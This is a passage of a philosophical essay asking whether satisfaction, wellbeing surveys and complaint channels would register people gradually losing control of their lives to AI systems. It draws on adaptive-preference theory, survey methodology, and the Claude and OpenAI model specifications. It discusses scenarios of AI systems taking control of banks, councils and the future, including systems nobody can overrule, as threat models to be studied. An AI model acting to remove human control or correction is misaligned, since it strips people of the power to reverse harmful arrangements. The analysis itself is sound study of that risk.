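Pettit's argument applies only if there is a master, and there may not be one. In the gradual scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, competition can take control away from everybody, including the people who run the companies. Berlin's argument still applies there, because people can lose options without anyone removing them. Critics of Pettit also object that a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away very little freedom.

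Neither argument establishes how much freedom is worth. *When Autonomy Breaks* assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. That is too strong as a general rule, since people join armies and enter monasteries and do not always regret it. Krook supports the assumption with the history of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that the slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This refutes slavery's defenders only by denying that the slaves were content. *When Autonomy Breaks* concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. Berlin and Pettit do not need that claim, because their arguments apply even to a slave who really is happy. Much of a reader's horror at that example may also come from the whippings and slave auctions, which the teacher does not face.

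### Reasons to take people at their word

Baber doubts that the usual examples of adaptive preferences involve changed preferences. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, and it can persist without craving. A dieter who has stopped longing for cheese still prefers it to tofu, and would eat it if it weren't fattening. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, would gladly have taken a better job, but she thought, with good reason, that she could not get one and saw no point in being miserable about it. Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum writes about, stayed with a violent husband because she expected to end up on the street if she left, and she did leave when it turned out that her family would take her back.

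For contrast, Baber describes the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. They grew attached to their captors, rejected help from officials and defended the robbers afterwards. Their preferences really had changed, since they did not take the chance to escape. Baber thinks such cases are rare.

This is a defence of the women's good sense, but it does not help satisfaction surveys. The teacher's possible situations can be ranked in the way Baber ranks Jayamma's:

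1. She runs her own affairs and feels no frustration.
2. The system runs them and she feels no frustration.
3. The system runs them and she is frustrated.

Her answer of 9 shows that she is not in the third situation, but she might still prefer the first to the second, because she might be as calm as Jayamma and for the same reason. If the company reopened the option and she took it at once, Baber would say she had preferred it all along. If she turned it down with full information, she would be better off as she is, because in Baber's theory autonomy has value only as a means to satisfying preferences.

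The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the same behaviour often fits both. Baber thinks the government programme taught the village women in Andhra Pradesh that an improvement was feasible, while Nussbaum thinks it challenged their entrenched preferences. Everyone agrees that the women needed the water, so it matters little who is right. It would matter more if a campaign persuaded the teacher to want her chequebook back.

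Baber also suggests that survey respondents sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In some countries a third or more of women have said that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many of them were reporting the local rules, especially if they had never heard of any others. In Nigeria the share fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, which fits Baber's explanation but would also fit a real change of mind. Similarly, someone who has never dealt with a bank that hears appeals might tell a pollster that automated refusals are acceptable and mean only that this is how banks work.

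In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference to how much it should count. A preference may deserve less weight for some other reason, such as being based on false information, but that would be a defect in any preference. People often come to love the town that a job took them to, and nobody discounts their affection because they had little choice about moving. On this view, the fact that the teacher became content after losing her options does not discredit her contentment.

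Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, is more selective. He separates several processes that can look alike from outside:

- A person still wants something but comes to believe that it would be wrong to want it or act on it.
- She concludes that her wants can't be met or don't count, and gives up.
- She stops wanting something because the want has little chance of success and is making her unhappy.
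- She decides, without evidence, that the thing is not worth having, as the fox did.
- She works up a distaste for it that vanishes as soon as she can get it.

Breakey defends only the third, which he names Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. It spares people disappointment, anxiety and the discomfort of wanting, and it stops hopeless aims from crowding out the others. He thinks most of the troubling cases in the literature belong in other categories. Vasanti, for instance, hated being beaten but had resigned herself to it.

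He also argues that this kind of adaptation can increase a person's control over her life. The Stoic Epictetus held that whoever can grant or refuse what you want is your master, so someone who wants nothing from others has no master. This is almost the opposite of Berlin's view, and it is somewhat persuasive for a person who has truly stopped needing what she lost. But the teacher still wants her bills paid and her pension invested. She depends on the company for both, so by Epictetus's standard the company has become her master.

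Breakey conjectures that everyone needs control over some part of life. He finds a hint of this in the way people who can do nothing to improve their situation tend to become passive and unhappy instead of adapting. If so, a widespread loss of control should eventually lower scores on wellbeing surveys. However, this kind of helplessness comes from trying and failing, and the teacher seldom experiences failure because the system usually gives her what she asks for.

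There is also evidence that outsiders are poor judges of other people's lives. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate or serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outside observers would assume their daily lives were undesirable. Their testimony is among the best evidence on whether their lives were bad, because somebody who has lived with an impairment for years may know which losses turned out not to matter. Explaining their answers away as the result of lowered expectations presupposes that their lives were bad.

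A single interview study cannot show that every such report is accurate, and nearly half of that group did not give a favourable one. But it does show how easily observers can use the idea of adaptation to dismiss people who know more than they do. The teacher also deserves to be heard, since she has lived both with and without control of her own affairs. Disabled people have not generally said that control is unimportant, however. Since the 1970s the independent living movement has campaigned for their right to choose and direct their own assistants. Their views are a reason both to doubt outsiders and to take the loss of control seriously.

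In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) objects that overriding people's testimony about their own lives is disrespectful. Terlazzo distinguishes *primary recognition respect*, which means letting people live by their own convictions, from *secondary recognition respect*, which means treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's approach secures the first, because she wants governments to offer people capabilities without forcing anyone to use them. Terlazzo argues that it fails to secure the second, because a state that declares certain capabilities part of any truly human life tells a citizen who disagrees that she has misunderstood her own life.

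The problem is worst for people who were once deprived. Suppose two women, after much thought, see no value in some item on the list, and only one of them grew up without it. On one reading of Nussbaum that Terlazzo considers, the privileged woman counts as an authority on the item's value, while the deprived woman's preference counts as adaptive however long she reflects, unless she changes her mind.

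Terlazzo's objection still allows some policies. She distinguishes rules that people can accept as a way of living together, such as the American constitution's rule that each state has two senators, from assertions of moral truth, such as the one in the Declaration of Independence. A government could require every AI supplier to let customers leave, and present this as a rule for living together, without telling the teacher that a fully human life includes doing one's own accounts.

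### Khader's reply

Serene Khader tries to keep the idea of adaptive preference while avoiding these faults. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, quotes her definition of an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that others believe she might be persuaded to change if she examined it and had better conditions.

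The definition does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious, and Khader does not infer that the person lacks autonomy. The person may be choosing sensibly among bad options, and she may neglect her own good in one part of life while pursuing it vigorously in another. An apparent conflict with flourishing is therefore a reason to talk to her. Khader asks outsiders to start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with the person what it means for her.

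She also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make, and each has a likely counterpart among users of AI.

- *Psychologizing the structural* means taking someone's choice for her real preference when she is making the best of a bad situation. A man who does all his banking through an AI agent may not like it at all. His branch has closed.
- *Misidentifying imposed trade-offs* means overlooking that a person is giving up one good to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her income and physical safety. In a much milder case, a daughter who lets an assistant answer all her letters may be buying time to nurse her father.
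- *Confusing difference with deprivation* means failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. A monk who leaves every practical decision to his abbot, or to the abbey's software, may have exactly the life he wants.

The reviewer finds these mistakes illuminating but rejects Khader's treatment of autonomy. The reviewer thinks Khader concludes that people are autonomous because labelling them non-autonomous is harmful, and objects that a harmful label can still be accurate. The reviewer also asks why a rational choice under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference, which is close to Baber's complaint. Khader admits that some people might deliberate carefully and still not prefer to flourish, and that these are the difficult cases for her.

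The teacher doesn't fit Khader's definition of an adaptive preference well, because her preference may not conflict with basic flourishing and she formed it in comfort. Yet the company gives her no way to overrule the system or leave. An official could therefore rule out an adaptive preference and still need to investigate whether she has lost power. Khader's procedure suits that investigation better than her definition does. When there is independent evidence that people have lost control, somebody should ask them about it before deciding that they are either victims or fine.

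### What would she endorse on reflection?

A popular compromise between trusting contentment and overriding it is to ask what a person would endorse on reflection. Breakey takes a version from Donald Bruckner, who holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. The test concerns her reasons for keeping the preference, not how she acquired it. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents, hoping to get rich, forced her to practice tennis relentlessly as a child. As an adult she loves the game for its own sake, and being made to stop would be a real loss to her.

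*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, applies this standard to reliance on AI. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can supply it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide this while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

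Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than satisfaction because it allows for a user who is pleased now but would object if she thought about it. In ordinary use, though, Claude has to predict what she would endorse, and its own help may have influenced her views. Askell and colleagues provide some checks that don't depend on her current approval, including any wish she has already expressed to do things herself and the accumulated human wisdom that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive. They also want people to come away from Claude feeling better off, but a contentedly disempowered user would easily pass that test.

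OpenAI puts more emphasis on ability. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, and facilitating it means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user could warmly endorse an arrangement that weakened this ability, so the value can count against her dependence even if she approves of it.

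It has to be weighed against the others, though, and the approach is founded on faithfulness to human intent. The two conflict when the teacher intends to stop deciding things. The Spec also has guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. A record of what she wanted at 65 might reveal that she has drifted, whereas a record of recent approvals would make the drift look like settled preference. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company does not let models choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, since that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Terlazzo has much the same worry about states.

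The difficulty with any such standard is that reflection may have adapted along with everything else. Suppose that when the teacher reflects, she values a way of life at

V = G + w × C

where G and C are material outcomes and control, as before, and w is how much she cares about control. Under the AI system G is 7 and C is 2. If she ran her own affairs, G would be 6 and C would be 8.

| Weight on control (w) | Value of the AI-run life | Value of the self-run life | What she endorses |
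|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 | Running her own affairs |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 | The AI system |

She switches at a weight of one-sixth. Suppose people who run their own affairs tend to have a weight of 0.3, and a few years with the system lowers it to 0.1. On reflection, she will then endorse whichever life she is already living. Correcting her beliefs would not help, because she has made no factual mistake. Thinking harder would not help either, and if she asks the system to help her think, its influence may grow.

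Terlazzo's version of the standard works a little better here. She suggests that the common feature of adaptive preferences is that people would be unlikely to want them after considered reflection *in better circumstances*. She also holds that a preference should stop counting as adaptive if it survives much thought and a variety of circumstances. If the teacher's weight stayed below one-sixth both with the system and without it, her endorsement would be good evidence that the arrangement suits her. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the test is inconclusive, and it seems better to admit that than to declare one of the two sets of values authentic. In practice, the test also requires that people can still live both ways, which a permanent loss of control would prevent.

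### If the AI is benevolent

Perhaps a society under AI control would be so well run that people would be right to be content. In its profile of the problem Kulveit and colleagues raised, 80,000 Hours gives as one reason not to worry that a future without human control might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Humanity might even decide one day that it is happy to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. A hedonist should find this easy to accept, and an objective-list theorist might too, if the gains were large enough.

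Krook objects to human disempowerment even if it is benevolent. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in her own interest. People would have to choose between submitting and asserting themselves with worse results. Courts appoint conservators and can remove them, but nobody could do that for a species under guardianship.

In a related reply, 80,000 Hours describes the danger as an unintentional and perhaps irreversible handover of control that few people would endorse. The systems that inherited control might have no conscious experience, or might compete until little of value remained. People who can still reverse the arrangement can recover if they discover that they misjudged it.

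How much the power to take control back is worth depends on whether people would use it. Suppose life under the system is worth 9, with a 5% chance that it deteriorates to 1, and that taking control back in that case would return it to 6. Keeping that option is then worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 on average, which justifies giving up 0.2 in efficiency. If people are so used to the system that they would notice and react only half the time, the option is worth 0.125, which no longer justifies the loss. The numbers are invented, but they show that contentment can weaken the protection that reversibility offers, because that protection depends on somebody still watching for reasons to take control back.

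Another objection to a permanent handover applies even if everyone alive endorses it on reflection. Breakey argues that a person's adapted preferences are good reasons for deciding what happens to her, but not for distributing opportunities to others. Her own situation made it sensible for her to stop wanting something, and other people may not share that situation. By this reasoning, the teacher may leave the system in charge of her savings for the rest of her life, but her contentment gives the bank no reason to stop offering self-managed accounts to people who are now 30.

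## Do wellbeing surveys register a loss of control?

Contentment proves little in principle, but a national wellbeing survey could still detect most of the losses of control that matter in practice if people who lose control of their lives usually become less satisfied. The contented 80-year-old teacher would then be a rare case. Whether surveys detect these losses depends on what interviewers ask and on how people's answers change after they have lived with a loss for some years.

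### What interviewers ask

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives national statistical offices a set of questions to use. Its core module has three questions and takes about a minute. The first is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. The second is about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are, and the third is about how much pain they have felt over the past week. An office with room for only one question should ask the first.

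The OECD (2013) recommended five core questions, three of them about the previous day's emotions. The new edition moves emotions to an optional module, partly because answers about a single day are informative only in very large samples. That module covers whether people felt happy, worried, calm or sad yesterday, and offices with room for more questions can add anger, joy, tiredness and stress.

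Another common instrument is the Cantril ladder, which Gallup uses in its World Poll and which supplies the country rankings in the *World Happiness Report*. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. Each respondent therefore sets her own end points. If the teacher's idea of the best possible life no longer includes running her own affairs, she can place herself a step higher even though nothing else in her life has changed.

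None of these questions is about control. In the OECD's core and extended modules, the word "control" appears only in an anxiety screening question about being unable to stop or control worrying. A few optional items come closer. One is about hope, which interviewers can explain as including a sense that one can bring about good outcomes. The closest is in the module on *eudaimonia*, the feeling that one is living well, where respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life".

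The OECD uses that statement to measure autonomy. It comes from *Assessing autonomy, competence, and relatedness briefly* (Martela and Ryan, 2024), which defines autonomy as self-direction and a sense of volition. In a sample of 353 British adults, answers to the item correlated at 0.81 with those to an established four-item autonomy scale, so it works well as a short version. But the answers also correlated at 0.71 with life satisfaction, which means the two measures share about half their variation. Adding the item therefore gives an office less new information than it might expect. The teacher could also truthfully agree with the statement, because she wants to sing in a choir and visit her sister, and she does both.

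The OECD's *Cross-cutting experimental module and question banks* (2025) collects questions on newer topics, such as whether people felt others treated them with respect. Again, no item concerns control. One of the scales it lists treats acceptance as part of wellbeing and includes the statement "I accept the various conditions of my life". Someone who has accepted losing control would score higher on that scale than someone who still minds.

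Mexico's statistical office comes closer to asking about influence. According to the OECD (2025), the office's 2025 survey included a question on whether people feel their opinions count when they and their partner make decisions. Together with two other questions about the relationship, this question markedly improved the office's statistical models of wellbeing. The OECD's modules contain no similar question about a bank or a ministry, but the OECD advises offices to collect data on civic engagement and governance alongside subjective wellbeing.

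### Getting used to a loss

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of people's feelings to return to their usual level after something good or bad happens. Many early studies compared different people at a single point in time, which made the results hard to interpret. If people with paraplegia were fairly happy, they might have adapted, or they might have been unusually cheerful before their accidents.

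In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by comparing people with themselves over time. They used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2003 and collected over 130,000 answers about life satisfaction. For each of six events (marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child, layoff and unemployment), they estimated a separate effect for the first year afterwards, the second year, and so on up to five years or more. The later effects should be about as large as the first if people do not adapt, and should disappear if they adapt completely.

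The later effects did disappear for every event except unemployment. Some years after losing a husband or wife, for example, people's life satisfaction was on average back where it had been. This doesn't mean that the marriage hadn't mattered or that the survivor had got it back, because the score measures how people rate their lives now rather than what they have lost.

"Complete adaptation" here means that the researchers could no longer detect an effect. Their data included only 123 men who lost a spouse, so they could have missed a small lasting effect. Other analyses of divorce reached different results. One found partial adaptation in the same German survey, and another found that divorced people in Britain ended up more satisfied than before. Still, adaptation is common enough that a steady score several years after a loss is weak evidence that there was no loss.

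### When a 7 stops meaning what it did

Someone who has adapted feels as well as she did before, but another person might feel worse and still give the same number because its meaning has changed for her. Health researchers call this change in meaning *response shift*. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out the standard theory in 1999 to explain why patients with serious illnesses often reported a stable quality of life even as their health got worse.

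In their account, a person's standards can change, so that the teacher now gives a 7 to the kind of week she would once have given a 5. Her priorities can also change, so that she knows she has no say over her money but gives money little weight when she rates her life. Or she may define "my life" differently, so that it no longer includes the town council, only her flat and her friends. The OECD recognises that people may judge their lives, sometimes unconsciously, against a standard they consider appropriate, and a change in that standard will change their answer.

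Researchers can detect response shift with the *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier situation again by their present standards. Suppose the teacher rated her life a 7 five years ago and gives it the same rating today. If she now rates her life of five years ago a 9, she has lost two points by her current standards, which a comparison of the two original ratings would miss.

In 2006 Schwartz and colleagues pooled the results of 19 studies of response shift in patients. Ignoring direction, the average shift was about 0.3 standard deviations for overall quality of life and less than 0.1 for pain. Among the men in the German survey, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was about 1.8 points, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be roughly half a point. A shift of that size could hide a moderate loss but not a disaster. Findings from hospital patients also may not apply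 to people whose health is fine and whose bank has changed.

The then-test relies on memory, and people's memories of how satisfied they were may have changed along with their standards. The OECD's optional questions include a similar, simpler one about how satisfied people were with their lives one year ago. An office that interviews the same people every year could compare their answers with what they said at the time. In the 2013 edition the question went back five years, but the OECD shortened the period to make answering easier. That probably makes the answers more accurate but less useful for detecting a slow drift.

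### Are all the steps the same size?

Bond and Lang (2019) raise a more basic difficulty in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. A person who answers 7 is presumably happier than she would be at 6, but nobody knows by how much. To say which of two groups is happier on average, researchers have to assume something about the size of the steps. Bond and Lang show that the data can settle the ranking without such assumptions only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold, and these conditions failed in all nine areas of happiness research they checked. This difficulty is separate from response shift because it arises even if everybody uses the scale in the same way, as they note in their 2015 slides.

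An invented example shows how a result can reverse. Suppose happiness h, as measured on the scale, follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Before AI, μ = 7 and σ² = 1. Afterwards, μ = 7.2 and σ² = 2.25, because most people have gained and some have lost. People appear to be happier on average.

But perhaps each step up the scale is worth less than the step below it. One way to express this is to let a person's real wellbeing be

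W = −e^(−ch)

where a larger c means that the value of the steps shrinks faster. The average of W is then −e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2), so a wider spread lowers it. With these numbers, average wellbeing falls after AI whenever c is greater than 2 × 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.32. At that value, a step from 3 to 4 is worth about 3.6 times as much as a step from 7 to 8. Someone who finds that plausible should conclude that AI made people worse off on average, and someone who thinks the steps are about equal should conclude the opposite. The survey answers are the same in both cases.

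In their 2016 draft, Bond and Lang report that many well-known findings reverse under a moderate skew of this kind. They also reject the joint assumption that happiness follows a bell curve and that disabled and non-disabled people translate their feelings into answers in the same way. This matters because disabled people are the usual example of successful adaptation, but the result does not show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

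Several economists have replied, and the OECD concludes from the debate that wellbeing data are meaningful for outcomes that policymakers care about. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue that most findings would reverse only if people used the scale in implausibly uneven ways. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer timed people's answers, on the theory that people hesitate when they are nearly torn between two options, and found that the conventional methods are mostly valid. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed people in three countries and found that the lower someone's score, the more likely they were to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood soon afterwards. The relationship was close to a straight line, which is some evidence that the steps on the scale are roughly equal.

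These replies seem good enough for most purposes. But Kaiser and Oswald's check works because unhappy people tend to leave what makes them unhappy, so it supports the scale as a measure of discontent. It does little to validate the scale as a measure of power, because people who are glad to have lost control will not try to leave, and people with no other bank to use cannot.

### A fall inside a rising average

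Even when people do mind, the published figures can hide it. Suppose that 4% of a country's population receives a housing benefit, and the government hands all decisions about it to an AI system that nobody can overrule. The recipients' average satisfaction falls from 7 to 6. The system saves money, taxes go down, and everybody else's average rises from 7 to 7.1. The national average is now

0.04 × 6 + 0.96 × 7.1 = 7.06

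which is slightly higher than before. The OECD recommends reporting more than the average, including the share of people with low scores and breakdowns by age, gender and education at the least. For life satisfaction, a low score means 4 or less. If most of the recipients have gone from 7 to 6, that share hardly changes. If recipients make up about 4% of every age group, gender and level of education, the average rises in each of those groups too.

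A separate figure for recipients would reveal the fall. The OECD's minimum sample of 2,000 would include about 80 of them. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a one-point fall in their average between two such surveys is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. If only 1% of the population received the benefit, the sample would contain about 20 recipients, too few to be confident that the same fall was real. An analyst would also probably look at recipients separately only if she already suspected that something had happened to them.

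### Do people mind losing control anyway?

A defender of surveys can accept all this and reply that control is a special case. Perhaps people do not get used to being powerless the way they may get used to a bigger house, so their scores would stay low for as long as the loss lasted. In the toy model, control would then contribute to satisfaction directly, whatever people expect. Unemployment, the exception in the German data, is the natural place to look for such an effect.

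Clark and colleagues observed 1,087 men and 1,019 women becoming unemployed. They found little evidence that the men adapted, however long they stayed out of work. Clark had earlier examined unemployment in three panels and concluded that it starts off bad and stays bad. Poverty appears to be similar. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used data on almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell more when their poverty was deeper, and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor.

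This counts against the view that deprived people always learn to be satisfied. Sen's poor and overworked person, whom others have taught to be content, seems quite unlike the average poor person in Germany. But the unemployment study followed people who had a job and lost it. The researchers had to leave out anyone already unemployed when the interviews began, because they needed to compare each person's satisfaction before and after losing the job. A study of this design could not have included the village women in Andhra Pradesh, because they had never had clean water.

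If AI systems take over banks and councils during the next twenty years, today's adults can compare the result with what they remember. Their children will have no satisfaction scores from before the takeover against which to measure a drop. A survey might therefore detect the loss of control while it is happening, then stop detecting it as one generation replaces another, even though nobody's satisfaction has recovered.

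The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since 1981, asks about control much more directly. People rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. Paolo Verme (2009) analysed the answers from more than 80 countries and found that they predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records, and argued that a growing sense of free choice was a major reason.

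These results are impressive, but both answers come from the same person in the same interview. Cheerful people probably give high answers to both questions, and people whose lives are going well may infer that they must be in charge. Moreover, the control question measures how much control people feel they have. The results are strong evidence that people who feel powerless tend to be dissatisfied, and so a good reason to expect surveys to detect losses of control that people resent. But the teacher does not feel powerless, and she might well answer 8 because her life is turning out much as she would like.

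### The nursing home and the house plants

Experiments can help establish cause and effect. In the most famous one, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of an American nursing home in the 1970s. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk about how much the residents could decide for themselves, including how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. He let each resident choose a plant to look after and which of two evenings to watch a film. On the other floor, he stressed how well the staff would take care of the residents. They also received plants, which the nurses watered, and the staff told them which evening to watch the film.

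Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the first group had improved, compared with 21% of the second. Among the residents themselves, 48% of the first group and 25% of the second said they felt happier. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

The experiment is often cited as evidence that control is good for people, but it is too small to be strong evidence. Each condition had a single floor, so a better nurse or an outbreak of flu on one of them could have produced the same pattern. Rodin and Langer also had to publish a correction because they had overstated the statistical significance of the difference in deaths. Chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten.

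Langer and Rodin gave people some control, but Richard Schulz accidentally came closer to testing what happens when people lose it. He arranged for students to visit about forty residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose the visiting times, some only knew the times in advance, and others received visits at random or not at all. The first two groups did better at first, but when Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits had ended, those groups had declined more than the others.

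That supports the idea that losing something is worse than never having had it. But the residents who only knew the timetable did about as well as those who set it. Perhaps they valued, and then missed, predictable visits from a friendly person. If so, the study weakens the case that surveys register a loss of control, since a reliable AI system can give people plenty of predictability without any control.

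### Can people need autonomy without wanting it?

The boldest argument for surveys comes from *self-determination theory*, a large body of psychological research on motivation. The theory holds that all humans have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with other people (Ding and Kuvaas, 2025). Just as a lack of vitamin C harms people whether or not they want it, a lack of autonomy should harm people even if they have stopped caring about it. If the theory is right, lowering their expectations would not protect disempowered people from this harm, and they could not stay contented for long.

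Martela and Ryan (2021) describe broad agreement about relatedness and competence, but say that only some perspectives include autonomy. The vitamin claim therefore needs a direct test, and Beiwen Chen and colleagues ran one in 2015. They surveyed 685 teenagers in Belgium and China, then 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Participants rated how well their lives satisfied each need and, in the second study, how much their lives frustrated it. They also rated how important the need was to them or how much they wanted more of it.

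In all four countries, people whose needs were satisfied reported greater wellbeing, and people whose needs were frustrated reported more ill-being. The strength of these links did not depend on how much people valued or desired having a need met. Participants who said they cared little about autonomy apparently suffered as much as everyone else when it was frustrated. This contradicts the idea that people can avoid the harm of losing autonomy by ceasing to want it.

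These results call for caution because the participants were young, they answered everything by questionnaire, and a one-off survey cannot show what causes what. Finding no difference between people who value autonomy and those who don't is also less informative if the second group is small.

A bigger limitation is that the theory counts an action as autonomous if the person endorses it. Its proponents distinguish autonomy from independence, so a person can rely on others autonomously. The scale that Chen and colleagues developed measures frustration through statements about feeling forced to do things or experiencing daily life as a chain of obligations. It measures satisfaction through statements such as "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". The teacher could reject the frustration statements and agree with the satisfaction statements, because she wanted the system to run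 her affairs and still does.

Chen and colleagues found that people who feel coerced tend to feel bad, even if they say they do not care about autonomy. They did not look for harm in people who have no power to overrule a system they like, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect any.

Competence may be a more promising sign. Someone who has handed over every difficult task could miss the feeling of being good at something, and one of the OECD's optional items is about getting a sense of accomplishment on most days. Whether people would miss that feeling depends on whom they credit for the results. Martela and Ryan measure competence with the statement "I can do things well and achieve my goals". A person with a capable assistant may achieve more of her goals and credit herself, so her score might rise while her unaided skills disappear.

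Martela and Ryan (2023) want national wellbeing statistics to include measures of psychological needs. This would be useful because a warehouse worker who takes every instruction from software might call her life satisfactory and still report feeling forced. It would help more in detecting unwelcome control than in detecting welcome dependence.

### What else unemployed people have lost

Unemployment and poverty are also imperfect stand-ins for a comfortable loss of control, because they involve many other losses. People who lose their jobs usually also lose income, colleagues, a sense of purpose and some social status. In principle, these losses could account for all of the misery in the German data.

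In the same data, Clark and colleagues treated layoff and unemployment as separate events, and found that people adapted to layoffs but, at least among men, hardly to unemployment. A layoff is a clear case of someone else making an important decision about a person's life. Past layoffs affected men for longer than women, but the effect eventually faded. Being out of work kept hurting for as long as it lasted, while having had no say in losing the job apparently stopped hurting over time. The comparison is rough, since people who are laid off may soon find another job and regain control as well.

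Two other findings suggest that status accounts for much of the harm of unemployment. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied when they retired. They still had no job, and their days may not have changed much, but nobody expected them to be working any more. In an earlier British study, Clark found that unemployment hurt men less in places where more people were unemployed.

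If that pattern holds for AI, the first few thousand people whom AI systems replace would be unhappy because most people around them would still have jobs, and their survey scores would show it. If the systems replaced nearly everybody and the government made up their incomes, being out of work would be normal and carry little shame. People would have lost far more bargaining power, because employers would no longer need anyone, but each person might report less distress than the first to lose their jobs did.

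### Which losses would show up

Whether people feel a loss of control day to day seems to affect their wellbeing scores more than how much control they lose. The table applies this to specific cases.

| Loss | Likely effect on survey scores | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a worker, who stays unemployed | A lasting fall | People adapt little to unemployment, at least while it is unusual |
| Software dictates a worker's every movement | Probably a fall, clearest on questions about autonomy | She feels forced |
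| A system that nobody can overrule refuses benefits to a small group | A fall in that group but perhaps not in the national average | Gains elsewhere outweigh it |
| A bank abolishes an appeals desk that most customers have never used | No change for most customers | Nobody misses it until a decision goes wrong |
| A person gradually hands over her affairs and life gets easier | No change, or a rise | She endorses the arrangement and feels no pressure |
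| Citizens lose influence over the state while services improve | No change, or a rise | The standard questions don't cover it, and one vote seldom alters daily life |
| Children grow up without controls that their parents had | No change | They have no earlier score to fall from |

The first row has the best evidence, from decades of interviews with the same people. The conclusions about comfortable loss are mostly inferred from what the questions cover and how people adapt to other things. None of these panel studies followed people who gave up control while their lives improved, and such people might become restless after ten years.

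## Why do complaint channels and opinion polls stay quiet?

Governments and companies also count complaints and commission opinion polls. Both can focus on a particular bank or benefits office, so they might pick up a loss that leaves life satisfaction unchanged. A large number of complaints usually means something has gone wrong, but a small number is harder to interpret, because people who are treated well rarely complain, and neither do people who are afraid, have given up, do not know what happened to them, or sincerely do not mind.

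### How an injury becomes a complaint

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that come before any dispute. *Naming* is recognising that an experience has been harmful. *Blaming* is holding a person or organisation at fault for it and believing that something could be done. *Claiming* is asking that party for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Before they could make a claim, they had to see this as a disease (naming) and hold their employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible (blaming).

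Few injuries reach a complaint channel. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most drop out early, when people do not recognise the harm, blame nobody for it, or mention it only to friends.

Suppose a council's AI system miscalculates housing benefit and underpays 1,000 tenants by £15 a month. The rates in the table are invented. Of the tenants who notice, 40% blame the council, and 20% of those complain.

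| | If 30% notice | If 2% notice |
|---|---|---|
| Underpaid tenants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice (naming) | 300 | 20 |
| Hold the council responsible (blaming) | 120 | 8 |
| Complain (claiming) | 24 | 1.6 |

The tenants lose £15,000 a month in either case. If only 2% notice, the council should expect one or two complaints, and there is about a one in five chance that it receives none, assuming the tenants act independently.

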